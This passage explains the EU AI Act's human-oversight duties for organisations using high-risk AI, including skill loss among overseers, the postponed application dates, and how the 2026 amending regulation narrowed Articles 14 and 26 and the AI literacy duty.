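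Organisations that use the systems have separate duties under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present certain risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. If the work can't wait during a suspension, people have to take over, so the duty to suspend is much easier to fulfil if the organisation has kept a reserve.

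Neither article sets out how overseers should stay competent. Organisations remain free to organise their own resources, and don't have to give overseers a minimum amount of practice or test them without AI. An overseer who has lost the skill arguably no longer has the necessary competence, but without a test the employer may never find out. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

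These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

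The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but limits their scope. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14's requirements for some products if other EU law provides at least equal protection.

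The amendment also weakened a more general duty on *AI literacy*. Organisations must now support staff in developing it but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Even a strict literacy rule would not solve the problem, because a reviewer can know a lot about AI and still be unable to find an error in a contract. The amended Act also calls for Commission guidelines on how to apply Article 26. Those guidelines could recommend that organisations regularly test how well their overseers work without AI and keep the results as evidence of competence.
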